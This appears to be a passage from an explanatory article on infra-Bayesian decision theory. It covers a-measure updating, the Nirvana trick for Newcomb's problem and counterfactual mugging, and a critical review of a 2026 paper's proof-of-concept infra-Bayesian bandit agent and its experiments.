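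This update is also harder to apply than Bayes' rule, which needs only a prior and an observation. It also needs the utility function, so an agent that does not yet know what it should value cannot use it. It needs the plan too, because the offset after signal 0 depends on what the agent would have done after signal 1, and the best choice after signal 1 depends in turn on what the agent does after signal 0. The agent has to solve for both choices together or compare whole policies, each with its own offsets, which is much of the work that updating was supposed to save.

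An agent also has less reason to stay consistent with its original plan if it was badly informed when it made the plan. It may later discover that it framed its original hypotheses wrongly, or have much more time to think than it had at the start. The update rule covers only evidence that the original hypotheses allowed for, and gives the agent no reason to follow a plan whose basis it no longer accepts.

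Learning doesn't always require the update, since imprecise UCB, the ellipsoid method and E2D all have regret bounds without it. A-measures matter more when the agent has to plan optimally in the middle of a history, or when the outcome depends on what it would have done in another situation.

### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

The best-known case of such dependence is *Newcomb's problem*. An agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the opaque box contains. But agents that take only the opaque box leave with $1 million, while agents that take both leave with $1,000.

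This environment is *policy-dependent*, because it responds to how the agent is disposed to act. Arora and colleagues devised policy regret for adaptive opponents, which respond only to the learner's past moves. A predictor, by contrast, can act before the first move and may react to what the agent would do in a situation that never arises.

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are built from ordinary environments, which react only to the actions the agent actually takes. A natural attempt to model Newcomb's problem uses a set of two environments, one for each prediction, and lets nature choose between them. If the agent takes only the opaque box, nature chooses the environment where that box is empty, and the agent gets nothing. If it takes both boxes, it gets at least $1,000. So the agent takes both, because the hypothesis allows the predictor to be wrong.

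The *Nirvana trick* rules this out by giving the agent an enormous reward, called Nirvana, if its action ever contradicts the prediction written into an environment.

| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Nature picks the worst environment for the agent, so it never picks one where the prediction is wrong and the agent receives Nirvana. The worst case over the set now matches the real problem.

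Solving counterfactual mugging, another standard puzzle, requires both the trick and the offset. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After heads, an agent that simply conditions on the result sees no gain in paying.

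An infra-Bayesian agent that sees heads still has two a-measures. In the environment where the prediction is "pays", the tails branch contributes an offset of $5,000, paying costs 0.5 × $100, and refusing leads to Nirvana. In the environment where the prediction is "refuses", the offset is zero, refusing costs nothing, and paying leads to Nirvana. The worst case is $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent pays.

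The Nirvana trick fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees the contents of both boxes before it chooses, and the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on finding it full. Even if the agent would do this, nature can pick the environment where the predictor expects otherwise and leaves the large box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction and never receives Nirvana's infinite reward. Its disposition to take one box therefore does not improve its worst case. If there is even a small chance that the box is full despite the prediction, the agent can contradict it. The expected reward in that environment is then infinite, so nature does not pick it.

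*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* analyses the opaque, transparent and noisy versions of Newcomb's problem, along with counterfactual mugging, for an agent that meets each problem repeatedly. It ends with a theorem that connects optimal behaviour in the infra-Bayesian model with optimal behaviour in the original problem under a condition called *pseudocausality*. This condition requires, roughly, that the outcome not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has zero probability, and the transparent version without noise violates it.

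*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* makes the Nirvana reward infinite, but notes that a reward of 1 in every later round is mathematically cleaner and fits learning theory better. The finite version covers fewer decision problems, however. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* uses a less artificial method, which lets the probabilities in a hypothesis add up to less than 1 and interprets the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction, such as a perfect predictor being wrong. When outcomes are scored as losses, missing probability adds no loss, so nature can't use it to make the agent's result worse.

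### A first implementation

This theory had no working agent for several years. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (accepted at a workshop of the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference), Manish Aryal and 14 co-authors describe what they call the first proof of concept. Their agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. It stores the corners of its infradistribution, scores each policy in a grid of candidates by its worst case, follows the best one, and applies the update above.

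The first experiment checks the code. On four two-armed bandits, an agent with a single a-measure and an ordinary Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses made identical choices when given the same random seeds, as the theory requires.

In the second experiment, nature chooses each arm's probability of paying 1 anew every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents are each certain of one corner of the range, so some of them play arm 1. Compared with the better arm, arm 2 can lose at most 0.3 per round and arm 1 can lose 0.5, so the infra-Bayesian agent has the lower worst-case regret. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also play arm 2. The experiment shows that a badly chosen prior can do harm, which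 most Bayesians would accept.

They also consider it correct that the agent never switches, however well arm 1 does, because nature might be luring it into switching. With two arms, the guarantee does not require this much caution. Over 10,000 rounds, always playing arm 2 can fall 3,000 short of the better arm, while Exp3's expected shortfall is at most 167 whatever nature does. Exp3 would therefore weaken the guarantee only slightly, and it would earn much more if arm 1 were reliably better. The paper does not include Exp3 or any other adversarial bandit algorithm as a baseline.

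The Newcomb experiment puts $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one, and its predictor is right with probability α. Taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the better policy throughout. But it knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn. The program also makes the distribution of outcomes depend directly on the policy, without the Nirvana trick. Any agent that computed each policy's expected reward from the same information would do equally well.

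The fourth experiment is the most informative because the agent has something to learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior over both.

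| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, a Bayesian with the right prior does exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, and one with a badly wrong prior does far worse. Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs, hardly helps with the wrong prior and has a median regret of 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution adds a lot to its regret. Each wrong pull there adds 0.4, so playing the worse arm for 100 rounds would produce a regret of 40.

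The reported figures fit a disaster on about 1% of pulls of the trapped arm, which makes that arm 9.6 worse per pull on average than the other arm in a risky world. In a safe world it is 0.4 better, so a Bayesian will avoid it once the probability it gives the risky world exceeds 4%. The large gap in the table therefore depends on a prior of 1% in a setting where 99% of worlds are risky. Such an error is a real danger for a designer who has no idea how common risky worlds are, but a modest amount of doubt in the prior would also remove that danger.

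The title's claim to outperform classical methods thus holds for the worst case and against particular priors. The proof of concept shows that the definitions are precise enough to program and that a few corners suffice to represent the agent's beliefs, but it cannot show that the method scales. Aryal and colleagues list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and decisions over several steps as future work, and say that their method's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. None of the four experiments compares the infra-Bayesian update with prior-by-prior updating, so we still don't know how often the offset changes what an agent does outside small constructed examples.
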